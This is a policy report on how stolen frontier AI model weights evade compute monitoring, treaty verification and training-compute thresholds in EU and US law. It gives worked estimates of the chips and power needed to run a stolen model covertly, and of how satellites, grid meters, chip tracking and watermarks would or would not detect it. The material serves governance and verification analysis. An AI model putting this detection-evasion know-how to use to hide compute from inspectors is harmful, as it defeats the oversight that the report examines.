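# Stolen model weights as a bypass of compute monitoring, treaty verification and sabotage-based deterrence

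## Why AI governance watches training runs, and what theft changes

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and few organisations can build one. Governments and researchers have proposed many schemes for keeping them in check, including laws that apply above a certain size of model, treaties that cap development, controls on chip sales, and threats to sabotage a rival's project. Most of these schemes assume that anyone who wants a frontier model must first carry out an enormous computation, called the training run, and that outsiders can see either the run or the equipment it needs. A state that copies the finished model from its developer's computers gets the model without doing the run. How well a scheme still works after such a theft depends on what its inspectors were monitoring.

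### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. RAND, an American research organisation, describes weights in its 2024 report on weight security as "the learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities of an AI model". In training, the network processes text cut into tokens (whole words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, the weights are adjusted slightly to improve later ones. A training run repeats this over trillions of tokens, usually on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The trained weights are stored in files that can be copied.

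Running the finished model to get outputs from it is called inference. Whoever has the weights and suitable chips can do it.

Both activities use compute, meaning chips and chip time. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Two standard rules of thumb relate a training run's total FLOP to the size of the model. Let N be the number of active parameters, which are the weights the model uses for any one token (many recent models send each token through only part of the network). Let D be the number of tokens in the training data.

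To process one token, the chips multiply each active weight by some number and add the product to a running total. That is two operations per weight, so inference takes about 2N FLOP per token. Training begins with the same pass, then works backwards through the network to find out how far each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much work as the forward one, another 4N. So training takes about 6N FLOP per token, and there are D tokens:

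training run ≈ 6ND FLOP

inference ≈ 2N FLOP per token

Dividing training compute by the compute needed to run the model for one token gives 6ND / 2N = 3D. One training run therefore uses as much compute as running the finished model for about 3D tokens. N cancels, so this holds for models of any size.

A hypothetical but reasonable example is a model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its training run would take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, as much compute as processing 60 trillion tokens in inference. A government office that ran a billion tokens a day through the model would need 60,000 days, or about 164 years, to use that much compute. A commercial service handling a trillion tokens a day would use it in two months.

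These approximations err in both directions. They leave out some of the extra work that very long inputs require. They also cover only pre-training, the main phase of training, so 3D understates the gap wherever a developer used a lot of compute in later phases such as reinforcement learning. But the gap is narrower in chip-hours than in FLOP, because chips generating text one token at a time usually run well below the speed they reach in training.

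### Why training became the thing to watch

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through compute. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute, and only compute is a physical good. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost without removing the original. A chip can be in only one place, and one user's work on it takes up capacity that others can't use at the same time.

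Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has four useful properties. It is detectable, because large clusters of chips fill industrial buildings and draw a lot of power. They calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. It is excludable, because the owner of a chip can refuse to let others use it. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also very narrow. In 2020 the Taiwanese firm TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a short summary of the same work, states that the tens of thousands of chips required for training "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously".

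Monitoring compute matters because a model's capabilities roughly track the compute used to train it. Researchers have found that a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size grow, a pattern known as scaling laws. Developers have responded by using more compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold over thirteen years. They also concede that training compute is only a rough proxy for capability, since particular skills can appear suddenly and better algorithms can achieve the same capability with less compute.

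Training runs are also less visible than this account suggests. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the regimes that the European Union, the United States and Britain have tried and found that all of them relied on compute figures reported by developers. Electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often it would raise a false alarm. How visible a run is also depends heavily on its scale. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, while the 25-megawatt cluster above would use 600,000.

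Still, most governance proposals focus on the training run, or on the stock of chips that could support one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how treaty inspectors might locate a country's AI chips and then check that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a forbidden run. They concentrate on pre-training but acknowledge that future agreements may also have to cover inference. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, ranging from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical attacks on data centres.

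Sastry and colleagues argue that monitoring the use of models instead of their development would be insufficient, partly because models can be stolen. Individual copies of a model run on relatively little compute, they argue, so the computers running them are extremely hard to find. Hackers or insiders could steal a closed model, and the thieves might be criminals or hostile states on whom legal penalties have little effect. They therefore favor governing development, which is harder to hide.

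This is a sound reason for governing developers, because a regulator who stops a dangerous model from being trained also stops anyone from stealing it. But the same facts weigh against using training runs to work out who has which models. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, but they rate trained models low on detectability and quantifiability and only medium on excludability. Theft moves the trained model without moving the more detectable compute.

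### How theft bypasses the signal

Set out in steps, the argument goes like this.

1. Inspectors infer who holds a frontier model from who has carried out a frontier-scale training run.
2. The inference is safe as long as every holder either trained its own model or received one openly, through a public release or a licence.
3. Theft separates the capability from the run. After it there are two holders, and there has still been only one run.
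4. The victim's run was visible, and the victim may have reported it in full. The thief's run was never needed, so there is nothing for inspectors to find.

Even a perfect register of every training run on Earth would omit someone who stole a model's weights, because the thief did not have to train the model. Better sensors are a sensible response to ordinary evasion, such as hiding a data centre or falsifying a log entry, but they do not help here.

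The argument has three limits. It depends on someone having trained a model worth stealing, so a cap on training that every developer obeyed would also cap what a thief could get. It applies fully only to schemes that monitor training alone. It also concerns only possession of a model, which isn't enough to do much with it.

A thief still needs chips to run the model, software to serve it to users efficiently, and staff to set it up and maintain it. Weights do not always reveal the network's exact design, so engineers may have to reconstruct some of it. Large-scale use is the most demanding. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. That seems right, but a thief could still use the model for many other purposes. Sastry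 and colleagues point out that some harms do not depend on how widely a model is deployed, because a pathogen design or a computer virus can spread after the model has produced it once.

Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief its successors. To get a better model, the thief must steal again or carry out a training run, which would produce the signal that compute monitoring relies on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, holders of stolen weights would also be free of the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to deploy their models safely.

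### What is publicly known about actual thefts

The same review found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light in the year since.

Several related incidents and claims have been reported. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, quotes Vice President J. D. Vance as warning in Paris in 2025 that "authoritarian regimes have stolen and used AI". Vance, as quoted, cites no case and does not say whether a model's weights, its source code or something else was stolen. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart describes an insider theft at Google, in which an engineer took more than 500 documents on chip design. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, an investment site's round-up and not a strong source, reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 2,000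 source-code files for about three hours in 2026, and that unreleased OpenAI models briefly appeared in a menu for some paying users. The site states that the OpenAI lapse did not expose weights.

American agencies have been more specific about a different practice, distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In September, Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA, CISA and the FBI say AI companies based in China are using distillation against American frontier models. This is a separate problem from weight theft because the copier never obtains the weights and still has to do some training.

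The absence of publicly known thefts of frontier model weights is some evidence that criminals have not stolen them to release online or hold for ransom, since such a theft would probably have made the news. It is much weaker evidence against theft by a state that kept the model to itself, because a successful secret theft would leave no public trace. Discovery can also come late. The SolarWinds intruders, who got into several American government departments through a software update, were active for about fourteen months before anyone caught them. A company that does discover a theft may hesitate to disclose it because of its customers and investors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The evidence does not show that states have stolen frontier weights, nor does it justify much confidence that they have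 not.

### Who knows, and what is left to see

What others can do about a theft depends heavily on who has found out.

A developer that knows its weights were stolen can warn its government, which can warn its allies and treaty partners, and all of them can reassess what the thief can do. They cannot usefully recover the weights, because the thief may have made more copies.

In a witnessed theft, the developer notices nothing but a third party does, most plausibly an intelligence service with access to the thief's networks. The service must then decide whether to act on the information, which may reveal how it was obtained. A state that wants to deter the thief with threats may be able to act on the information without sharing it. An international inspectorate cannot use it until the service shares it, and other members may reasonably ask for proof.

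An unseen theft is one that only the thief knows about, so everyone else believes that only the developer has the model. Any evidence has to come from the thief's use of the model: the chips it occupies, the power they draw, the traffic in and out, or perhaps a series of results too good for the models the thief admits to having. In this report, unqualified "weight theft" means a theft that the developer has not noticed, whether or not a third party has.

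Any scheme, whether a law, a treaty or a threat, raises three questions: what its inspectors observe, whether a thief still produces that signal, and if so, at what scale of use. The 3D relation shows why scale matters. A thief who runs a stolen model for a whole economy will use as much compute as a training run within months, and must find chips and electricity for it somewhere, but one who reserves the model for a few hundred analysts or hackers could go on for decades without using that much.

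## Running a stolen model in secret: a worked example

Suppose a state steals a model with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. The size of the state's operation, and so the chance that anyone notices it, depends on what the state wants the model for. Any figure below without a named source is assumed or calculated from assumptions.

### The run the thief avoids

By the 6ND rule, training took 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

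An Nvidia H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that developers have long used for training. Real runs fall well short of that maximum because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of the maximum, 20,000 H100s do about 7.9 × 10^18 operations a second and finish the run in 35 days, or about 700,000 chip-days.

That is a realistic size for a large 2024 model. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites Meta's figures for its largest Llama 3 model, which used 16,384 H100s over 54 documented days, or about 885,000 chip-days.

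The cluster draws 28 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling. Other estimates are slightly higher. Teague and colleagues' figure of 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s implies 30 megawatts for this cluster. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) allows 1.6 kilowatts per chip, which gives 32 megawatts, enough to power 26,000 American homes.

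### The fleet the thief needs

Suppose the thief runs 10,000 copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens a second, or a little over 2,000 words a minute. A "copy" is one stream of work, and many streams can share a single set of weights in memory.

Together the copies write 500,000 tokens a second. Each token takes 2N = 4 × 10^11 FLOP, so the copies need 2 × 10^17 FLOP a second. Chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, so this example assumes 10% utilisation. At that rate, the copies need about 2,000 H100s and 3 megawatts, a tenth of what the training cluster used. Sixteen H100s, the most that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered, could run about 80 copies on 22 to 26 kilowatts, roughly the consumption of 20 American households.

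The 3D relation suggests that the fleet could run for nearly four years before it had done as many operations as the training run. It would use as many chip-days as the training run in only 347 days, because its chips work at a quarter of the training run's efficiency. A verifier who counts chip-days therefore has a better chance of noticing the fleet than one who counts operations. The 16-chip cluster would take about 120 years to use as many chip-days as the training run, and about 480 years to do as many operations.

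### How far the figures move

Utilisation is the least certain assumption. The fleet needs 4,000 chips and 6 megawatts at 5% utilisation, but fewer than 700 chips and under one megawatt at 30%. A thief without the developer's serving software would probably start near 5%.

Memory can matter more than processing speed, because the chips must hold all the model's parameters, not only the active ones. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A model with 200 billion parameters in total, stored at one byte each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits easily. A model with two trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes, even if only 200 billion are active, and does not fit unless the thief stores it at lower precision.

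Fitting 80 copies on 16 chips is optimistic for long tasks, because each copy also needs working memory for the text it has read and written so far. Suppose a copy keeps track of 100,000 tokens. If each token takes 100 kilobytes, 80 copies need 800 gigabytes, which still fits on 16 chips. If each token takes 500 kilobytes, which is plausible for some designs, the 16 chips have room for only about 21 copies, and the fleet of 10,000 needs more than 6,000 chips for memory alone.

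Newer chips shrink the operation. Parshall calculates that one air-cooled server with eight Nvidia B200 chips does the work of about 18 H100s on roughly 18 kilowatts, including cooling. About 112 such servers could run the fleet on two megawatts. Power use per unit of computing is also falling at the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in the research group's survey of data centres, estimates that the Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents (each equal to the capacity of one H100 chip) and uses 237 megawatts for computing. It projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in 2028, which would cut the power per unit by almost two-thirds.

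Bigger models, by contrast, would need more chips and power. Developers of the leading models mostly do not publish parameter counts, but a site like Omaha gives some idea of how much training compute they now have. At 40% utilisation and in the 8-bit format that Epoch AI believes most frontier runs use, it could do about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, fifty times the training compute of the example model. If a developer used that compute to increase parameters and tokens equally, each would grow about sevenfold. Ten thousand copies would then need about 14,000 H100s and 20 megawatts, and the weights would no longer fit on sixteen H100s at one byte per parameter.

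A developer could also use the extra compute for more data or reinforcement learning, without increasing the model's active size. The fleet would then stay at 2,000 chips however large the training run became. Developers have a commercial reason to prefer this, since they pay for every token their customers use. So although the training run in the worked example is too small for a frontier model in late 2026, the fleet may not be far from the size needed to run one.

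### Four scales of use

The numbers of copies in this table are assumptions, and the other figures follow from the example. The power figures are based on 1.4 to 1.6 kilowatts per chip.

| Use | Copies | H100s | Power | Main remaining signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small specialist team | 80 | 16 | 22–26 kW | The people involved |
| National cyber programme | 1,000 | 200 | 0.3 MW | People, a modest chip purchase, traces on victims' networks |
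| Automated researchers | 10,000 | 2,000, plus about 8,000 for experiments | 14–16 MW | Power, cooling, chip purchases, staff, unexplained progress |
| Public service | 230,000 | 47,000 | 65–75 MW | All of these, and answers that anyone can test |

A specialist team might run the model on two servers to look for software flaws or check weapons calculations. Parshall estimates that a cluster of this size needs one hands-on repair a year, so maintenance would involve hardly anyone outside the team. Outsiders would most likely learn of such a team from a defector or an intercepted message.

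A national cyber programme is still physically small, but it breaks into other people's computers, so its victims may notice that intrusions have become faster or more numerous. They could not easily tell that the attacker was using stolen weights, since attackers can also use open models or buy access to commercial ones.

Network traffic reveals little at any of these scales. A token averages about four characters of English, so 10,000 copies produce about 16 megabits of text a second, roughly as much data as one high-quality video stream. Traffic grows if the copies read a lot of outside material or work on remote machines, but its volume would rarely be enough to identify the site.

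Thousands of automated AI researchers would also need chips for experiments, because testing a new training method means training models, if only small ones. The table's ratio of four experiment chips to every chip running a researcher is only a guess, but any serious programme would need many chips for experiments. A thief who uses the stolen model this way therefore loses much of the invisibility gained by stealing it. Some deterrence proposals also treat automated AI research as a red line.

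A public service handling a trillion tokens a day would need about 47,000 H100s, or half that many if utilisation doubled. Both the site and its customers would be easy to notice.

### Can anyone find the building?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that undeclared data centres "can be easily detected via satellite imagery" and would then become targets for inspection. But Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000, each drawing about 6 megawatts, and then join several into one training run. They would rather track the chips from the factory onward, because fewer than 20 plants make them, and use searches for data centres as a second layer.

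Much of this disagreement is about size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection weakens as a facility shrinks. Satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts, because its cooling equipment looks too large for the building. A data centre with 1,000 has air-cooled units like those on many ordinary buildings, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling. The 10,000 figure rests on one open-source analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

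On these figures, satellites would probably detect the example's training cluster but miss the fleet of 10,000 copies. A separate estimate cited by the same source puts the number of data centres above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000 worldwide, so a three-megawatt site would be one of many.

The best public survey supports the more cautious view. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Its analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. They usually learn where to look from company announcements, news reports and permits, and they acknowledge that they miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Some large sites are also hard to identify, such as Amazon's standard building, which can house tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling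 fans outside.

Epoch AI's 46% coverage is not a detection rate for secret sites. Epoch AI prioritises the largest facilities and has not tried to find everything, but most of the owners it studies are not hiding, and many advertise. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are well suited to tracking construction at known sites but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. The word "easily" is therefore too strong, except perhaps for the very largest sites.

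Heat is less useful for detecting the example's fleet than one might expect. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image with 3.5-metre pixels, sharp enough to show where the heat escapes, but that site uses 700 megawatts, more than 200 times as much as the fleet.

Electricity meters can detect much smaller loads if the inspector can trust them. Parshall studied clusters of 16 chips or more on the American grid and found that one with its own meter would stand out, because it draws a high and nearly constant load even when most businesses are closed. Utilities already do something similar. In British Columbia, the power company BC Hydro compared readings along its lines to find illegal cannabis farms, which Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each, and cut electricity theft by more than 80%.

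A cluster that shares a larger business's electricity meter is harder to find. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster. On that assumption, about 235,000 American sites could host 16 chips each. A covert training run of 10^26 FLOP would need around 130 of these sites, and fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one within two years. The American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

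Those odds favour the inspectors because training takes so many sites. A thief who needs only one 16-chip cluster gives inspectors a single target, and by the same method they would have to make about 112,000 visits a year. For the 2,000-chip fleet, about 330 inspections a year would be sufficient, because fewer than 1,000 American sites are large enough to hide it.

All of this assumes that a government is searching its own territory with meters it trusts. In this example the thief is a state, which probably controls the meters, the utilities and the inspectors. A treaty might give foreign inspectors access to the meters and utilities, but without one, rivals must rely on satellites and spies.

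Power readings can also show what a known data centre is doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) has since supplied the false-alarm estimate that Ansari found missing, at least for telling training from inference. During training, power rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Inference has no such regular cycle. In simulations, the paper's method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In small tests, only one disguise worked, and it required 93% to 267% more compute.

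This helps a treaty on training but does almost nothing about theft, because a site that runs a stolen model is doing inference and looks like any other inference site. The method might expose automated researchers when they train something large. But the simulations treat small training jobs as part of the normal background, so a programme of many modest experiments could go undetected.

Unusual hiding places matter less than they seem to. Teague and colleagues judge underwater data centres an unlikely site for a secret training run, mainly because large runs need constant repairs by hand. Meta's cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. This conclusion applies only partly to stolen models, because a server that breaks during inference stops only the copies running on it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of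 Artificial Superintelligence*, worry about converted industrial plants and suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter. That might be worthwhile for finding a site of hundreds of megawatts, but a three-megawatt fleet does not need a site as large as a smelter.

Tracking chips avoids having to find buildings, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect even classified government programmes to have bought their chips through traceable channels. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that data centres need many other specialised parts, so suppliers' records could help too. I still don't expect a small purchase to stand out.

 

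Koopmanschap and Barten report that public research has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and they expect further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. The 2,000 chips in the example are 0.2% of that million. A state with large data centres of its own may not need secret chips at all, because it could use 2,000 chips that are already known. Satellites and purchase records would then show nothing new, and a verifier would have to find out which model those chips were running.

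### Recognising the model

A stolen model behaves like the original, so if outsiders can query a suspect model, the developer can send the same prompts to its own model and compare the answers. A close match suggests theft but does not prove it, because a model distilled from the original would also resemble it. The developer can get better evidence by training its model in advance to give a particular response to an otherwise meaningless prompt. A model distilled only from ordinary outputs would be unlikely to give that response. Further training by the thief could weaken either test.

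Text watermarks are of limited use for detecting a stolen model. In most schemes, the serving software adds the watermark by slightly biasing which tokens it picks, and a thief who runs the weights on different software leaves that step out.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, put the mark in the weights themselves. They spread a 128-bit mark, which can record when and where the developer stored that copy, across randomly chosen weights in one layer. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, they could still read the mark without error. They did not test whether someone could deliberately remove it. The larger difficulty is that investigators must obtain the suspect weights to read the mark. They could use it to trace a leaked copy to a particular server, but not to detect a model that stays inside a government building.

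The chance that someone recognises the stolen model therefore rises with use, as does its power consumption. A public service lets the original developer run every test that only requires asking the model questions. A cyber programme leaves code and messages on victims' machines, which an investigator might tentatively link to the model. A specialist team may produce only reports for its own government, leaving outsiders no output to examine.

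### The theft in "AI 2027"

The best-known published account of weight theft is fictional. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, China steals the weights of Agent-2, an internal model that the leading American company uses to speed up its AI research. An AI system that monitors the company's network flags an unusual transfer, so the company learns of the theft almost immediately and tells the White House.

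The thief in the scenario, China, is also a large actor, with about 12% of the world's AI compute. By the time of the theft, it has gathered 40% of that compute at a huge data centre beside a nuclear power station. It wants Agent-2 for automated research, which depends on spare chips more than any other use in the table above. American officials know what China took and where China will probably run it.

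Both pieces of knowledge matter, but a satellite could provide only the second. If the monitoring system had missed the transfer, the data centre would have looked the same from above, and China would have appeared to be running its own models there.

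## Training-compute thresholds in law

Legislators set a training-compute threshold, and anyone who trains a model with more compute than that takes on extra duties, such as testing it for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents. Developers calculate their own totals, so a legal threshold doesn't require satellites or electricity meters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, let developers use either the 6ND formula or an estimate based on chips, speed and hours. Developers must believe their figure is accurate to within 30%.

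Compute thresholds suit legislators partly because developers have to reserve chips well before a large training run, so they can usually tell in advance whether it will exceed the threshold. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will, even if training has not finished. The Commission accepts that compute is a rough measure, but it considers a precise list of capabilities unworkable.

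The training-compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in California and New York. The model in the worked example took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so it exceeds only the EU threshold, and even its developer would have no obligations under the two state laws. A 90-day run at a site like Omaha, at about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, would exceed both thresholds.

### The EU's 10^25 presumption

Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold on other grounds. Providers of models in this class, called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

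These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The threshold is becoming outdated. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months and reported that the Commission had not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

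The Act places the duties on a model's provider, meaning a person, company or public authority that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Both parts of this definition matter for theft, because a thief has not developed the model and may never put it on any market.

"Placing on the market" normally means supplying a model for the first time in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". The guidelines extend this to in-house use when the model is essential to a service for other people or affects the rights of people in the EU. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house falls outside the Act.

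To decide whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider adds up all the compute that contributed to its capabilities. This includes fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. If the model began from existing weights, the compute used to train those weights counts too. A stolen model that was already above the threshold therefore stays above it, however little compute the thief adds.

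Under a separate European Commission test, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. For the worked example, that threshold is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 12 days on the original 20,000-chip cluster. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly 7,000 times less. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is one-third of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently large enough to qualify.

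### From a federal order to state laws

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered American policy through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies developing models above that threshold to tell the federal government about their training plans and safety tests, who owned and possessed the weights, and how they protected them. The requirement to report on weights came closer to tracking them than anything in the current state laws, though it still relied on what developers themselves knew. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Congress had enacted an equivalent.

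California then adopted the same figure, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed on 29 September 2025, applies to a "frontier developer", defined as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the 10^26 threshold. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

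A frontier developer must publish a short report when it deploys a new model, and must report certain accidents to the state. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These duties apply only to the person who trained the model, even though deployment determines when some of them fall due.

New York's RAISE Act now uses almost the same definitions. The original version also covered some models distilled from frontier models, if the compute cost more than $5 million (A&O Shearman, *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). Legislators dropped that provision in an amendment that the governor signed on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

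Both states count the original training run together with any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This leaves it somewhat unclear whether a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the original run as well as its own work. If so, any small company that adapted a large open model would become a frontier developer. The firm probably has to count only its own compute, because both definitions refer to compute "the person has used", and someone else used the compute for the original run. California's legislators also wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

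### Three holders of the same weights

The table assumes that the stolen model took 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP to train, which exceeds every threshold. It applies each law to someone in that law's jurisdiction who holds the weights, and compares the result with the US export rule of January 2025, which never took full effect.

| Holder | EU AI Act | California and New York | 2025 US export rule |
|---|---|---|---|
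| Foreign intelligence service | Not bound | Not bound | Breach, if it took the weights out of the United States |
| Domestic company using the model in-house | Probably not bound, though its use may count as market placement | Not bound | Breach only if it knew of an unlawful export |
| Firm that fine-tunes and resells | Bound if its own training passes the one-third line; otherwise uncertain | Probably bound only if it used more than 10^26 FLOP itself | Licence needed to send the weights abroad |

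The intelligence service most clearly falls outside these laws. The EU's definition of a provider can include a public authority, but a service that keeps the model for its own analysts does not supply it commercially. The Act also exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. California's law does not cover the service because it did not train the model. New York's law would exclude it even if it had, because a "person" under that law must be nongovernmental.

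A European company that runs the stolen model inside its own business is a harder case. If the model is essential to a service the company sells, that use would count as placing the model on the market under the guidelines. But the company did not develop the model or commission its development. The Commission might argue for a wider meaning of "develops", but the ordinary meaning does not include copying a finished file.

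New York's disclosure penalty appears not to cover a company that merely runs stolen weights, although part of its wording is broad enough to. The law sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the penalty is for failing to file a statement "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers.

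The EU's rules have a gap, possibly accidental, for firms that resell stolen models. If the stolen model was already on sale in Europe, its developer remains the provider, and a firm that fine-tunes it lightly does not become one. If the developer had never released the model, there may be no provider, because no one both developed and marketed it.

Under the closest rule in the guidelines, if a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly forbids its use inside the EU, a firm that then builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider. The Commission could reasonably extend this rule to theft, since a developer that never released its weights has not agreed to their sale in Europe. Nobody has tested this argument, and the guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide.

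### A rule on the transfer of weights

The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models, meaning models whose developers had not published the weights. The rule again set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, but it regulated the transfer of the weights, so it applied regardless of who had trained the model.

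An intruder who copies controlled weights from an American server to one abroad has exported them without a licence. American export law also forbids people to buy, store or use an item they know was exported unlawfully, so later holders of the weights could be liable too. Export controls would usually not cover a theft entirely within the United States, or the sale of a model's answers while its weights stay in the country.

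The rule would have done much less to reveal a theft. Customs officers cannot inspect a file that leaves over the internet, and a foreign intelligence service stealing weights has no reason to apply for a licence. The rule would mainly have governed lawful transfers, such as a developer placing its weights in an overseas data centre, and given prosecutors another charge once they had found a thief. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to begin, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

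### The bills before Congress

No federal statute has replaced the revoked order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress as of 4 December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the California and New York thresholds would remain in force.

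Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. This would not affect a spy agency that steals a model and keeps it to itself. It could help against someone reselling a stolen model if the rule covered whoever releases a model, because officials reviewing the application could ask where the model came from.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If a company had stolen a rival's model, evaluators there might notice that it was running a model it had no record of training. Evaluators might also notice weak security at a company before its model was stolen. In both cases, they would need access to internal systems as well as finished models.

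The revised FRONTIER Act leaves more to developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July scaled duties such as independent audits and incident reports to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An audit could examine how a developer guards its weights, but someone who held the weights without being a developer would have nothing to submit.

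These bills focus oversight on release, evaluation or presence inside companies, but Congress would still have to decide which models count as advanced. If it borrows the states' 10^26 figure, training compute will determine who the new regulator oversees, even though monitoring compute would not be the regulator's main work.

### Do the laws at least protect the weights?

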